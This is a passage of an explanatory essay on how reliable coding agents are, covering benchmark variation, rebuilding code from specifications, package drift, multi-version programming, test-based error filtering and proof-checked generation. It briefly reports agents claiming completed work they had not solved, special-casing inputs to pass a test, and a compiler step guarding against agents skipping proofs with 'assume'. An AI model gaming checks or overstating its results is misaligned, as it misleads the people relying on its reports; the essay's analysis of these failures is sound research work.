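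In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight agent set-ups five times on 188 tasks. Each task was to improve code without changing its behaviour, for example by clarifying its documentation or making its error handling safer. The averages were fairly steady across runs. In each run, between 62.7 and 68.6 per cent of the usable results from OpenAI's agent Codex passed the checks for unchanged behaviour, as did between 67.1 and 71.9 per cent of Claude Code's.

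These are totals, so they don't show whether the same tasks passed each time. A little arithmetic gives a rough idea. If every task were a separate toss of a coin that comes up "pass" 65 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of the total between runs would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 188) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Codex's was about 2. That would fit, for instance, a set in which two thirds of the tasks have the same result every time and the rest have a 50% chance of success. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the average can clearly stay steady even when luck plays a large part in individual tasks.

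### Rebuilding code from a specification

These results don't explain why a run fails. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) came closer by having agents rebuild existing code. The two Meta researchers took 72 changes that developers had made to a large company codebase by talking to a coding agent. The changes averaged about 42,000 characters, and the company had accepted all of them.

For each change, a model read the conversation and the finished code and wrote a specification in ordinary English. The model was told to leave out code and file names wherever possible, but to include facts that another agent couldn't find in the rest of the project, such as an agreed error code or a limit. A second agent then received the specification and the project as it was before the change, and had to write the change again without seeing the conversation or the finished code.

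The new version earned a score between 0 and 6:

score = 3t + 2c + a

Here t is the share of tests that the new code passed, and c is the share of conditions that it met. The tests were based on commands the developer had run in the original session. Each condition is a question about behaviour, and a model wrote the conditions without seeing the specification. The last part, a, is 1 if a model that compared the new code with the original judged that the new code did what the developer intended, and 0 otherwise.

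One of the changes was to a tool that deletes leftover records when a customer's account closes. The old version tried to delete every possible record, whether or not it existed, which used up a limited budget of write operations. The new version looked first. An agent working from the AfterVibe specification rebuilt it with a perfect 6. An agent working from the summary that the developer had written for reviewers failed both tests, met 3 of the 12 conditions and failed the overall comparison, for a score of

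3 × 0 + 2 × 3/12 + 0 = 0.5

The summary explained the idea quite well but left out that a failed read and a failed deletion need different codes, and that the tool may skip a customer only when two lists are both empty. It also didn't name a library that the project's build files had to switch to, so the code never compiled.

On average, agents scored 5.06 with AfterVibe's specifications and 4.23 with the developers' summaries. The comparison is a bit unfair to the developers, who were writing for people with the code in front of them. Length explains only part of the gap. The specifications averaged 6,960 characters and the summaries 2,129, but agents still scored 4.81 when Paltenghi and Chandra asked for much shorter specifications, which averaged 2,117 characters.

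At the other extreme, specifications that kept file names and snippets of code scored 5.55. They contained nearly 63 per cent of the distinctive names and values in the original code, compared with 39 per cent for the standard version, so the agents were partly copying.

Each agent worked from a specification written for the purpose, but only 37 of the 68 changes that the graders could assess (54.4 per cent) passed all three checks. Technical faults stopped the graders from assessing the other four. The average score was as high as 5.06 out of 6 because the scoring gives partial credit.

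Paltenghi and Chandra next tried to improve the specifications. For each of the 31 changes that had scored below 6, a model compared the failed version with the original, looked for what the specification had left unclear, and rewrote the specification. A new agent then tried again, up to three times. Counting the best attempt for each change, the overall average rose to 5.74. Some of this rise is probably luck. Scores for the same specification vary with a standard deviation of about 0.49 points per task, so the best of four attempts will usually beat the first even if the specification hasn't improved. The model also had information about exactly which condition had failed, so it could write the answer into the specification.

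The grading relies heavily on models too. To test the graders, Paltenghi and Chandra ran them on code that should have failed. The untouched project never passed, and code from an unrelated change passed only once in 70 attempts. But when a model removed about half of each change, 47 per cent of the incomplete results still passed.

The tests were weaker, since on 58 per cent of the tasks they passed before anyone had made the change, often because the developer's command only checked that the project compiled. Tests account for half of the score, so an agent that did nothing would have earned about 1.7 points. The gap between 4.23 and 5.06 is therefore better evidence than either number alone.

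### Failures that look alike

Paltenghi and Chandra ran the agent three times on each specification and compared the results in pairs, 200 in all. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, based on how many short strings of characters the two versions share.

| Pair of rebuilt changes | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both succeeded (5.5 points or more) | 0.888 |
| Both failed | 0.856 |
| One succeeded and one failed | 0.835 |

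Changes for unrelated tasks scored about 0.18, by a slightly different calculation.

When both runs in a pair failed, their versions were nearly as alike as when both succeeded. This is surprising because random slips, such as one run forgetting an empty list and the other mixing up two error codes, would make failed versions differ from each other much more than successful ones. Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that the specifications had gaps, which separate runs filled with the same wrong guess. Chance seems to matter more in pairs where only one run failed, which were the least alike.

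The inference is plausible but not certain. Two versions of a long change can be almost identical and still fail for different reasons, since one wrong line hardly affects the similarity. A faulty test would also fail two similar versions that are both correct. Checking whether both versions in a pair failed the same conditions would give stronger evidence. Still, the finding agrees with what Richter and Papadakis saw in much smaller programs, where ten samples often behaved identically and were all wrong.

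The difference matters because running an agent again helps only when the failure was due to chance. If a run fails by chance 30 per cent of the time, three attempts will all fail only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the specification omits an error code that nobody could guess, the hundredth attempt will probably fail like the first unless someone supplies the code.

### The same specification for a different agent

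Paltenghi and Chandra used a single model throughout, both to write each specification and to read it, so the two agents probably shared habits and assumptions. A sentence that another model would misinterpret might have been clear enough for this one.

Grynets and colleagues at the software company EPAM tested what happens when one agent writes the specification and another uses it. They asked for a tool that converts database scripts from Oracle's version of SQL to the version used by PostgreSQL, a free database. Once an agent had built the tool, they ran it on 1,802 scripts and measured how much of its output was valid SQL.

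| Agent that built the tool | Agent that wrote the specification | Valid SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro | Kiro | 33.7% |
| Kiro | Gemini | 43.5% |
| Google's Gemini | Gemini | 45.5% |
| Gemini | Kiro | 0% |
| Gemini, second attempt | Kiro | 2.3% |
| GitHub's Copilot | Copilot | 43.5% |
| Copilot | Kiro | 43.4% |
| Copilot | Gemini | 63.0% |

Two agents did better with Gemini's specification than with their own. But Gemini failed almost completely with Kiro's specification, which Copilot had no trouble using. Kiro's specification was about 1,600 lines long, compared with 190 for Gemini's.

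Missing information can't be the whole explanation. When Grynets and colleagues had Gemini rewrite Kiro's specification in its own way before building, the share of Gemini's SQL that was valid rose to 43.6 per cent. When Copilot did the same, its share fell from 43.4 to 14.1 per cent. Letting the agents look up parts of the specification as needed, instead of reading it all at once, resulted in 13.8 per cent for Gemini and left Copilot's share about the same.

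Nearly every figure comes from a single attempt, and the one combination that the team repeated shows how much results can vary. Gemini's two attempts with Kiro's specification both produced almost no valid SQL, but the first scored 0.68 and the second 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the words and symbols matched the correct scripts. The first attempt evidently produced text that resembled the right answer but didn't parse, while the second produced something else entirely. With that much variation, a difference of 10 or even 20 points between two rows of the table could be chance. The experiment shows that moving a specification between agents can go badly wrong, but it gives little evidence about which agents work well together.

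C programmers seldom have this problem when they move a program from GCC to LLVM, and if they do, they can check the C standard to see whether the program or the compiler is at fault. When Gemini fails with Kiro's specification, there is no comparable standard for deciding whether the specification or the agent is at fault.

### Different packages on every run

Two programs can pass the same tests and still include very different third-party code. Most software relies on packages, which are libraries that other people wrote and published. A project lists the packages it needs in a file, and an installer downloads them along with any packages they depend on.

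*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 projects written by Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, running each on a clean machine with only the packages the project listed. Without any repairs, 68.3 per cent worked. The rate was 89.2 per cent for Python, 61.9 for JavaScript and 44.0 for Java. Of the 95 projects that didn't fully work, only 10 failed because of a missing package, and more than half failed because of bugs in the code. Each agent attempted each task once, so the study doesn't measure how much the projects would vary if an agent were given the same task again.

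A follow-up by Vangala and Malik (2026), *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, did measure that. They used 50 tasks, such as encrypting a file or converting an image, in each of four languages. They ran Claude Code three times on each task in each language and the other two agents once, for 1,000 runs. Claude Code's first attempts worked 96 per cent of the time in JavaScript but only 18 per cent in Java. If a program didn't work, they pasted the error message back into the conversation, up to ten times. With this help, Claude Code eventually succeeded on every task.

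Claude Code never listed the same packages in all three runs. That was true of all 183 combinations of task and language that Vangala and Malik could compare. They measured the overlap between two lists A and B as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of packages on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.14 for Java, 0.11 for Python, 0.09 for C++ and 0.07 for JavaScript. In Python, three runs of a task mentioned 5.5 different packages on average, and only 0.2 of these appeared every time.

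The overlap may exaggerate how much the programs differ. The researchers had asked for a complete list, including the packages that other packages need. For example, installing pandas, a Python library for data analysis, also installs five other packages. A list with only pandas and a list with all six lead to the same installation, but their overlap is 1/6. Claude Code also added at least one outside package about 92 per cent of the time on tasks that the researchers judged solvable with a language's built-in library.

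An agent's choice of package can matter even when the program's behaviour stays within what the user asked for, which is all the rule for compilers requires. Unlike the registers a compiler chooses, packages have licences, may have security holes, and depend on maintainers who may abandon them. If a company checks the packages in one version of a program and then has an agent write the program again, it will probably have to repeat the check. Developers can avoid this by keeping the list of packages and telling the agent to use nothing else, which makes the choice of packages part of the specification.

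Many failures were also easy to repair. Of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts in C++, 28 failed because it had assumed the machine had a system library that was missing. It fixed all 28 after it received the error message.

### Whether several versions are safer than one

Engineers have long hoped to make use of variation. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and all the versions run together. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. It was expensive because a company had to pay for every version, but an agent can write another one cheaply.

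In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the central assumption with 27 programs that people had written independently from one specification. If the programs failed independently, two of them would rarely fail on the same input. In fact they failed together far more often than that. Two other researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had published an explanation the year before: some inputs are harder than others, for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, and p the average of θ(x) over all inputs. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is then

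P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose that programs fail on 1 per cent of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, the variance is zero and two versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs. If a tenth of the inputs cause all the trouble, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, they fail together once in 1,000. And if every version fails on the same 1 per cent, because the specification was wrong about those cases, the second version adds nothing.

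In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in code from 14 models. They requested nearly 25,000 programs for each of three programming-contest problems and compared them with old submissions by people. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both got the same test wrong, then calculated how many times less often a pair fails than a single program.

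Pairs failed less often than single programs, but the improvement was much smaller than independence would predict. For one problem, checking whether one number divides the factorial of another, the team discarded the worst programs until the rest failed on 1 test in 100,000 on average. If those programs failed independently, a pair would be 100,000 times more reliable than a single program. Pairs written by models were 119 times more reliable, and pairs written by people were 212 times more reliable. Pairs with one program from each did best, at 407 times, apparently because programs by people and models tend to fail on different tests. These figures are uncertain because most of the remaining programs passed every test, so a single remaining bug can largely determine the result. Having models write the two programs in different languages, such as C++ and Java, also improved reliability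 in many cases.

On another of the problems, about the prime factors of factorials, models wrote programs that failed nearly every test, probably because they got the exact layout of the output wrong. Raising the temperature makes programs more varied, and on the other two problems a pair of programs from the highest setting failed 3.5 and 4.7 times less often than a single program. On this problem, a pair failed only about 1.15 times less often at any temperature, so random variation helped little against a mistake that nearly all the programs shared.

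The contest problems are tiny, and the models may have seen solutions to them in training. The way of counting is also generous, because a pair with one correct program helps only if something can tell which one is correct. That is possible in an emergency shutdown system, which can stop the machine if either program calls for it. When two payroll programs print different amounts, someone knows there is a problem but still has to find out which amount is correct.

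### Comparing versions to find the missing decisions

A disagreement between versions can be useful even if nobody plans to run more than one of them, because it may reveal a question that the specification left unanswered. Snyder used agents this way, having several build the same server and finding that they had made important decisions without asking.

The server was for DNS, the system that turns a name such as `example.com` into a machine's address. Snyder's company, exe.dev, rents out virtual machines that start within seconds, and each gets its own name. Outside DNS services sometimes took minutes to pass on a new name, so the company wrote its own server. That server ran only in Oregon, which made it slow for distant customers, and it briefly went down whenever the company updated it. The company needed copies around the world that always held the same data.

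People settled the main points of the design in a meeting. The system would have one central server, with copies at the edges that save their data and only add new entries to it. Several agents then each built the whole system, including tests, and Snyder wrote down the answers to their questions as short instructions. Afterward, Snyder had new agents compare the versions and list the interesting differences.

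One difference was in how the agents handled the central database going back to an earlier state, for instance because someone restores a backup. Suppose an edge server has entries 1 to 500. The central database returns to entry 450, then adds new ones up to 520. The edge server asks for everything after 500 and receives entries 501 to 520. It now has the latest entry but still holds the old versions of 451 to 500, so it could go on sending customers to the wrong machines. The agents all noticed the problem but solved it in "wildly different ways". Snyder chose to give every entry a randomly generated "timeline" label. The edge server sends the label of its entry 500 with each request, and if that doesn't match the label in the central database, the edge server discards its data and copies everything again.

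The first design had left this out, and a person reading it might easily have missed the omission too. Snyder went through the other differences, tried some of the options and added more instructions. After two more rounds, the document covered most of the important decisions, from the company's goals to the exact form of some heavily used data.

This is a single case, reported by the person who devised the method, and Snyder doesn't give the cost of building the server so many times. It also took an experienced engineer to judge which differences mattered. Claude and Codex, for example, agreed that Claude's version was more elegant and Codex's more thorough, but that doesn't settle how the server should behave. The comparison also reveals only decisions that the agents made differently. Using agents from two companies presumably helps, as pairing programs from different sources did, but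 if every agent had ignored the restored backup, it would not have appeared in the list of differences.

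## How errors pass through a stack with a probabilistic step

A compiler translates a mistake in the source code as faithfully as it translates correct code. If an agent makes `share` return 0 where the payroll department needed it to report an error, the machine code also returns 0. The layers below the agent add hardly any mistakes, but they can't remove this one. The number of wrong changes in a finished program therefore depends mostly on how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them somebody catches.

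### From one change to fifty

Let p be the probability that an agent's change is right, and c the share of wrong changes that the tests catch. Assume for now that the tests pass every right change. The share of accepted changes that are wrong is then

w = (1 − p)(1 − c) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Suppose the agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the tests catch 80 per cent of its errors (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 changes, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The tests stop 80 of the wrong ones, so the team accepts 920 changes, and 20 of those (about 2.2 per cent) are wrong.

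A project needs many changes. If errors are independent, the chance that n accepted changes are all right is (1 − w)ⁿ. For an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, 50 changes come out like this:

| Share of errors the tests catch | Accepted changes that are wrong | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 4% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 95% |

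A more accurate agent helps too. If it were right 99 per cent of the time and the tests still caught 80 per cent of its errors, all 50 changes would be right about nine times in ten.

The last column assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue in real projects. At an error rate of 2.2 per cent, about one change in 50 is wrong on average, whether or not the errors are independent. But if one misunderstanding tends to spoil many changes, more projects will have no errors and a few will have many. In the extreme case, where a misunderstanding spoils either all 50 changes or none, all 50 are right about 98 per cent of the time. Later changes also build on earlier ones, so they may spread an error or reveal it.

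### What agents' tests catch

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' tests tell right fixes from wrong ones. Agents wrote tests for 619 reported problems in real projects, and the team ran those tests on an average of about 45 right and 89 wrong attempted fixes per problem. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 89 per cent of the wrong fixes but accepted only 50 per cent of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74 per cent of the wrong fixes and accepted 76 per cent of the right ones.

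If a is the share of right changes that the tests accept, the formula becomes

w = (1 − p)(1 − c) / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time, about 2.5 per cent of the changes that pass GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be wrong, compared with about 3.6 per cent for Claude's. GPT-5.6-sol's tests are stricter and would also reject half of the correct changes. Lu and colleagues left out the problems that were easiest to write tests for, so results on ordinary problems may be better.

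One problem involved a setting that lists a server's network addresses. The project's official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's test did not, so it accepted a fix that the official tests reject. Its test also required an error when the list was empty, and so rejected a fix that the official tests accept. The problem report mentioned neither the order nor the empty list. "Right" here means whatever the official tests require. When a request leaves such choices open, p has no definite value until somebody makes them.

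An agent's own report that it has finished is a much weaker check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in all its trials but solved the problem in only 44 per cent of them.

The share of wrong changes among those that pass also depends heavily on the task. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, in which the agent had seen a test pass. Even when the agent had run the file with the relevant tests, 28 per cent of its fixes failed the hidden tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 repaired programs that had passed their tests to a website with more complete tests, and only 4 failed. Those programs had been nearly correct before the repair, which left less room for new mistakes.

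### Trying again until the tests pass

When the tests reject a change, the team can have the agent try again. In the invented example, the agent retries the 80 rejected changes and gets 72 right and 8 wrong. The tests miss an average of 1.6 of those 8, so 1.6 of the 73.6 newly accepted changes are wrong, which is again 2.2 per cent. Further rounds produce more accepted changes with the same share of errors, because a retry replaces only the changes that the tests caught.

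In practice, the share of accepted changes that are wrong tends to rise with retries, because the tasks that need them are harder than average. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 800 of the 1,000 tasks and is right half the time on the other 200. It is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, and the first round still leaves 20 wrong changes among the 920 accepted. But every rejected change now belongs to a hard task. If the team retries until every task has passed, 33 of the 1,000 accepted changes are wrong, or 3.3 per cent.

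Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry short Python problems until a program passed a small set of tests, then ran a much larger set on it. Weaker models produced more programs that passed only the small set, and several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a benefit to each correct program and a penalty to each undetected wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero when the penalty was larger than the benefit. The models are old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also found that less accurate models produce more false passes.

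Reading the error message before trying again changes the odds of an agent's next attempt. The message may help the agent find the real fault, which raises p. It may also show the agent how to satisfy only that test, for example by treating `share(10, 0)` as a special case, and then passing the test is no longer evidence that the program handles other inputs correctly. A filter that never accepts a wrong program, such as a proof checker with a correct specification, would avoid this problem, because w is zero however many attempts the agent makes.

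### When the code and the tests share a mistake

A single figure for c doesn't show that some errors are much harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from misreading the request, and the same agent writes the tests from the same misreading. The tests catch none of those errors, and more tests from the same agent would hardly help. If the tests catch 80 per cent of the other errors, c is 40 per cent, as in the second row of the table, and the chance that 50 changes are all correct falls from one in three to one in 25.

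*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined this effect in five models. The study used wrong solutions to Python problems, excluding those that failed more than half of the reference tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests did not close the gap. Both kinds of tests ran more than 95 per cent of the lines on average, so coverage alone would not have revealed the difference.

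Starting a new conversation doesn't help if the mistake is in the request. *Verification Trap* (2026) added to programming problems the false statement that the input list was already sorted. Models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, which would have exposed a program that relied on the false statement. Adding an irrelevant statement didn't have this effect. Someone who knew where the lists came from could have corrected the false statement in a few seconds.

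### What the lower layers still guarantee

Some errors never reach the tests because a lower layer catches them first. A type checker, which is usually part of the compiler, checks that each operation receives the kind of data it expects. If an agent changes `share` to the version that takes three arguments, any call that still passes two will stop the compilation, so the agent can't overlook one even in a large project. For this class of error, c is 1, apart from rare compiler bugs.

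The version that returns 0 compiles because 0 is a valid `int`. The compiler would also accept `total * people`. Type checkers catch mismatches between parts of a program, so they don't catch a misunderstanding that is consistent throughout it.

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and other resources a program can use. If the sandbox blocks the network, a payroll program can't send salaries to a stranger, whatever code the agent wrote. But the program can still write the wrong salaries to a file it is allowed to change.

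*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) classifies the errors in 86,726 programs that failed to compile or to run properly. Seven models wrote the programs in four compiled languages. Even the largest models often made simple mistakes, and the code often lacked basic checks on input or memory use. A C compiler lets many such omissions through, while languages with stricter rules catch more of them. Because every program had failed, the study doesn't show how often models make errors.

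Agents normally compile their code and run it before handing it over, so people rarely see the errors that lower layers can catch. Most of the remaining errors are in code that runs without failing but does the wrong thing.

### Keeping the code, the prompt or the specification

A team using a coding agent has to decide which artifact to keep as its source of record, which a compiler user does not. The error calculation is relevant to that decision.

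Suppose a team has repaired its 50 changes until all of them are right. If it keeps the code, the changes stay right until somebody edits them. If it keeps only the prompts and regenerates the program, the agent makes all 50 decisions again. With the invented figures, the chance that all 50 are right is one in three. A repair survives regeneration only if the team also added a test for it or a sentence to the specification.

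| What the team keeps | Debugging | Version control | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | Correct the faulty line, and it stays corrected | Shows every changed line, but not the reason | Has no effect until the next edit |
| The prompt | Reword the request and regenerate, which may change other parts | Shows new wording, but not its effect | Probably produces a different program |
| A specification with tests | Add the missing rule and a test for it, then regenerate | Shows which requirement changed, but not which unstated choices did | Tests protect what they cover, and the rest may change |

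Keeping only the code also has a drawback, because the conversation with the agent is the record of what the developer wanted. Without it, the next person or agent has to guess the developer's intent from the code.

A specification with tests can work well for a small program whose correct outputs are clear. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) introduced whenwords, a library with no code that turns times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". Users give its specification and tests to an agent, which writes the five functions in whatever language they need. The author tried this in seven languages and in Excel formulas. Larger programs are harder to rebuild this way, and agents often did not fully succeed even with AfterVibe's specifications.

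Regeneration also affects people outside the team. LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) points out that if each user generates a private version, there is no official one, which makes security, debugging and legal compliance harder. If a thousand users each generate their own program, nobody knows which programs have a given fault.

### Specification-first tools

Several companies now offer tools built around written specifications. In *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*, Brooker introduces Amazon's Kiro with the story of the high-level languages of the 1950s and 1960s. Kiro takes the developer through three documents. The first lists requirements, with acceptance criteria in the form "given, when, then". The second describes the design, and the third breaks the work into tasks that refer to numbered requirements.

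GitHub's Spec Kit works with many agents. A team using it first writes a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change. For each change, the agent then produces a specification, a plan and a task list, with checklists for unanswered questions. An agent interprets the checklists, so nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three ways of using a specification. A team can write one before the code and then drop it, keep it to guide later changes, or treat it as the source and never edit the code by hand. Böckeler tried Kiro and Spec Kit and found that they mostly supported the first way, although GitHub promised more. Only Tessl was exploring specifications as source, with a do-not-edit comment at the top of each generated file. When she generated code several times from one Tessl specification, the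 code still varied, and she had to make the wording more and more specific to get repeatable results.

The workflow could also be far too heavy for a small task. Given a small bug to fix, Kiro produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit had a different problem: the agent treated its research notes on existing classes as instructions and wrote the classes again. Both examples are from the September 2025 versions, and the tools have changed since.

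The best evidence on how people use such tools comes from *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and 266 active public projects. The guidance for both Spec Kit and OpenSpec, another popular tool, is to keep implementation details out of the specification. Yet a model that judged a sample of 1,000 documents found such details in 77.6 per cent. Three quarters of those named things like classes, functions or library versions, which can change without altering the intended behaviour.

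About 81.5 per cent of the specification files had only one recorded commit, so nobody appeared to have revised them. This figure overstates how many were never revised, because it misses revisions made before a file was moved, and OpenSpec moves every finished change to an archive. But practitioners also said they often fix bugs by prompting the agent directly, which changes the code but not the specification. Suppose the specification gives users 30 minutes before they must log in again, and the code gives them 60. Either the agent didn't follow the specification, or someone later chose 60 and never updated the document. An automatic check can find the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

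Most interviewees thought specifications had made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code had improved. Experiments are scarce. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added steps that check each document against the project's code, and a model's rating of the results rose by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared two versions of the specification workflow, so it doesn't show whether writing a specification helps.

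There is still a reasonable case for writing one. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that a quick, vague prompt only postpones the work to later rounds of correction. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from developers working out what they want before they delegate. If so, that thinking matters more than the document, and any planning would do.

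### Whether a detailed specification is already code

Programmers often joke that a specification precise enough to generate a program is code. Gabriella Gonzalez argues this seriously in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents and comes with a specification from which users can have their own version built. The specification lists database fields, gives formulas for the delay before a retry, and includes whole algorithms in a notation very close to a programming language.

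Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the document. After Claude fixed several bugs in the result, the program ran without error messages but made no progress on the trivial task of creating an empty repository. So in her view, the document had the form of code but was not precise enough to replace it.

Symphony's specification is only about a sixth as long as the program that OpenAI supplies, so there is some saving, if not a reliable one. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* also rejects the general claim. A specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, while code is one member of that set. In the notation used earlier, I(d) is the set of programs that fit a description d. Let A be the set of programs that the customer would be happy with. The description is sufficient if

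I(d) ⊆ A

Someone who wants a program to convert miles to kilometres may not care whether it multiplies by 1.6 or 1.609, or which web framework it uses. Then A is large, and a one-sentence request can be enough. The same request isn't enough for an engineer who needs three decimal places.

This seems the better account, and it explains why both sides have convincing examples. A description can be much shorter than the code when most of the open choices don't matter, but its length approaches that of the code as more of them matter. The problem is that A is rarely written down, as with Keles's note-taking app.

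A common reply is that agents can read the existing project as well as the description. If every other function in the payroll system returns `false` on failure, an agent asked to add error handling to `share` will probably do the same. The surrounding code rules out many of the programs that the request alone would allow, without anyone having to write a longer specification.

However, existing code shows what earlier programmers did, including their mistakes, and seldom why. Agents can also follow it over newer instructions. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* reports that most agents soon drift from a written specification and follow the stronger signals in the codebase. If the code supplies decisions that the specification leaves out, the team can't throw the code away. The reply is a good defence of short requests, but it counts against treating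 the specification as the source.

### Languages whose main writers are agents

If teams keep the code and agents write most of it, the design of programming languages may change. José Valim (2026), who created the language Elixir, considers this possibility in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*. He doubts that agents will replace compilers by writing assembly directly. A desktop application would need a separate assembly version for each kind of processor. To avoid maintaining them all, developers would want one common form and a program to translate it, and that program would be a compiler. Different languages also provide different guarantees, and no single low-level language could provide them all.

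He expects syntax to matter less. Many languages have added shortcuts that save people from typing repetitive checks, but repetition isn't a problem for agents. He thinks a new language "for coding agents" that focuses on syntax is designed around the limits of today's models. He would rather have agents write out details that people find tedious, such as the exact type of every input and result, because this gives the compiler more to check.

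Valim lists four ways to get a guarantee. A language can make a mistake impossible to express, a checker can find it before the program runs, the running system can block it, or tests can look for it. The language Rust, for example, lets `share` return a value that may be absent:

```rust
fn share(total: i32, people: i32) -> Option<i32> {
    if people <= 0 { return None; }
    Some(total / people)
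}
```

Before using the result as a number, a caller has to write what should happen when there isn't one. The compiler can therefore help catch a missing value that a silent 0 would have hidden. A person might find it annoying to write this extra code in a thousand places, but an agent can do it with little effort.

Valim presents these ideas as opinions that will probably change, and he gives no measurements. Gonzalez's experience shows one limit to them, since her generated program passed Haskell's type checker, one of the strictest in common use, and then sat idle. The Rust version of `share` would also compile if it multiplied instead of dividing. To rule that out for every input, somebody would have to write a machine-checkable rule that, for a non-negative total, the result times the number of people must be as close to the total as possible without exceeding it.

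## Generated programs checked by proof

A rule like the one for `share` is useful only if something enforces it. A proof checker can enforce it by accepting a program only with a proof that the program obeys the rule on every input. Several research teams now have language models write both the program and the proof. Nobody has to trust the model, because a program that breaks the rule has no valid proof.

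### Checking each translation

CompCert's proof covers the compiler, so its developers have to update the proof whenever they change the compiler. In the late 1990s researchers proposed an alternative called translation validation, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks each translation. For a source program S and its compiled code C, the checker tries to prove that every behavior of C is also a behavior of S, written B(C) ⊆ B(S). A successful proof holds no matter how the compiler produced C.

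Compilers can replace division by 4 with a shift. The shift alone turns −7 into −2, but the correct result in C is −1. A correct compiler therefore adds 3 to negative numbers first, so −7 becomes −4 and the shift gives −1. A validator compares the division with the shift for every possible number. If the compiler omitted the correction, the validator would report an input on which the two differ, such as −7.

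The same check works when a model does the translating, and *The New Compiler Stack* concludes that any system in which a model changes code directly needs such a check. LLM-Vectorizer has a model rewrite loops to process several numbers at once, then submits the result to Alive2, a validator for LLVM. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 accepted only 38.2 per cent of the test programs. Some of the others may have been correct, because an automatic validator can fail to verify a correct program. Newer systems have the model write the proof too, so the checker only has to verify it.

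### A program made of constraints

Translation validation needs a source program with defined behaviour, and someone who starts with only an idea doesn't have one. In *Djinnlang*, which Simon Henniger, Stephen Chong and Nada Amin of Harvard presented in September 2026, a specification takes its place. The programmer writes no instructions, only constraints on the result. This function finds the largest number in a list:

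```
func max(nums: seq<int>) -> r: int
requires |nums| >= 1:
    r in nums
    for n in nums:
        n <= r
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that the list has at least one number, and every call to `max` needs a proof of this. The remaining lines mean that the result `r` is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. The `for` means "for every n" and is not a loop that runs. The constraints could come in any order.

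Compilation has four steps:

1. A translator called djinnc turns the specification into definitions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It also writes a file of obligations with empty bodies. For `max` there are four, one for the program itself and three for proofs.
2. A coding agent fills in the bodies. It can run the verifier, read the errors and try again as often as it likes.
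3. djinnc checks that the agent hasn't cheated. It translates the specification afresh, compares every obligation with the agent's file word for word, and searches the file for Dafny features that skip a proof, such as `assume`.
4. Dafny's verifier accepts or rejects the program and proofs. If it accepts them, the Dafny compiler produces an executable.

### Exactly one right answer

Most verification tools let programmers specify as little as they like. Djinnlang requires a function's specification to settle its output completely. Let pre(x) mean that the input x meets the precondition, and q(x, o) that the output o meets all the constraints for x. The agent has to prove that no valid input has two acceptable outputs, which is the unambiguity condition:

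∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

It also has to prove that every valid input has at least one, which is the existence condition:

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ ∃o: q(x, o)

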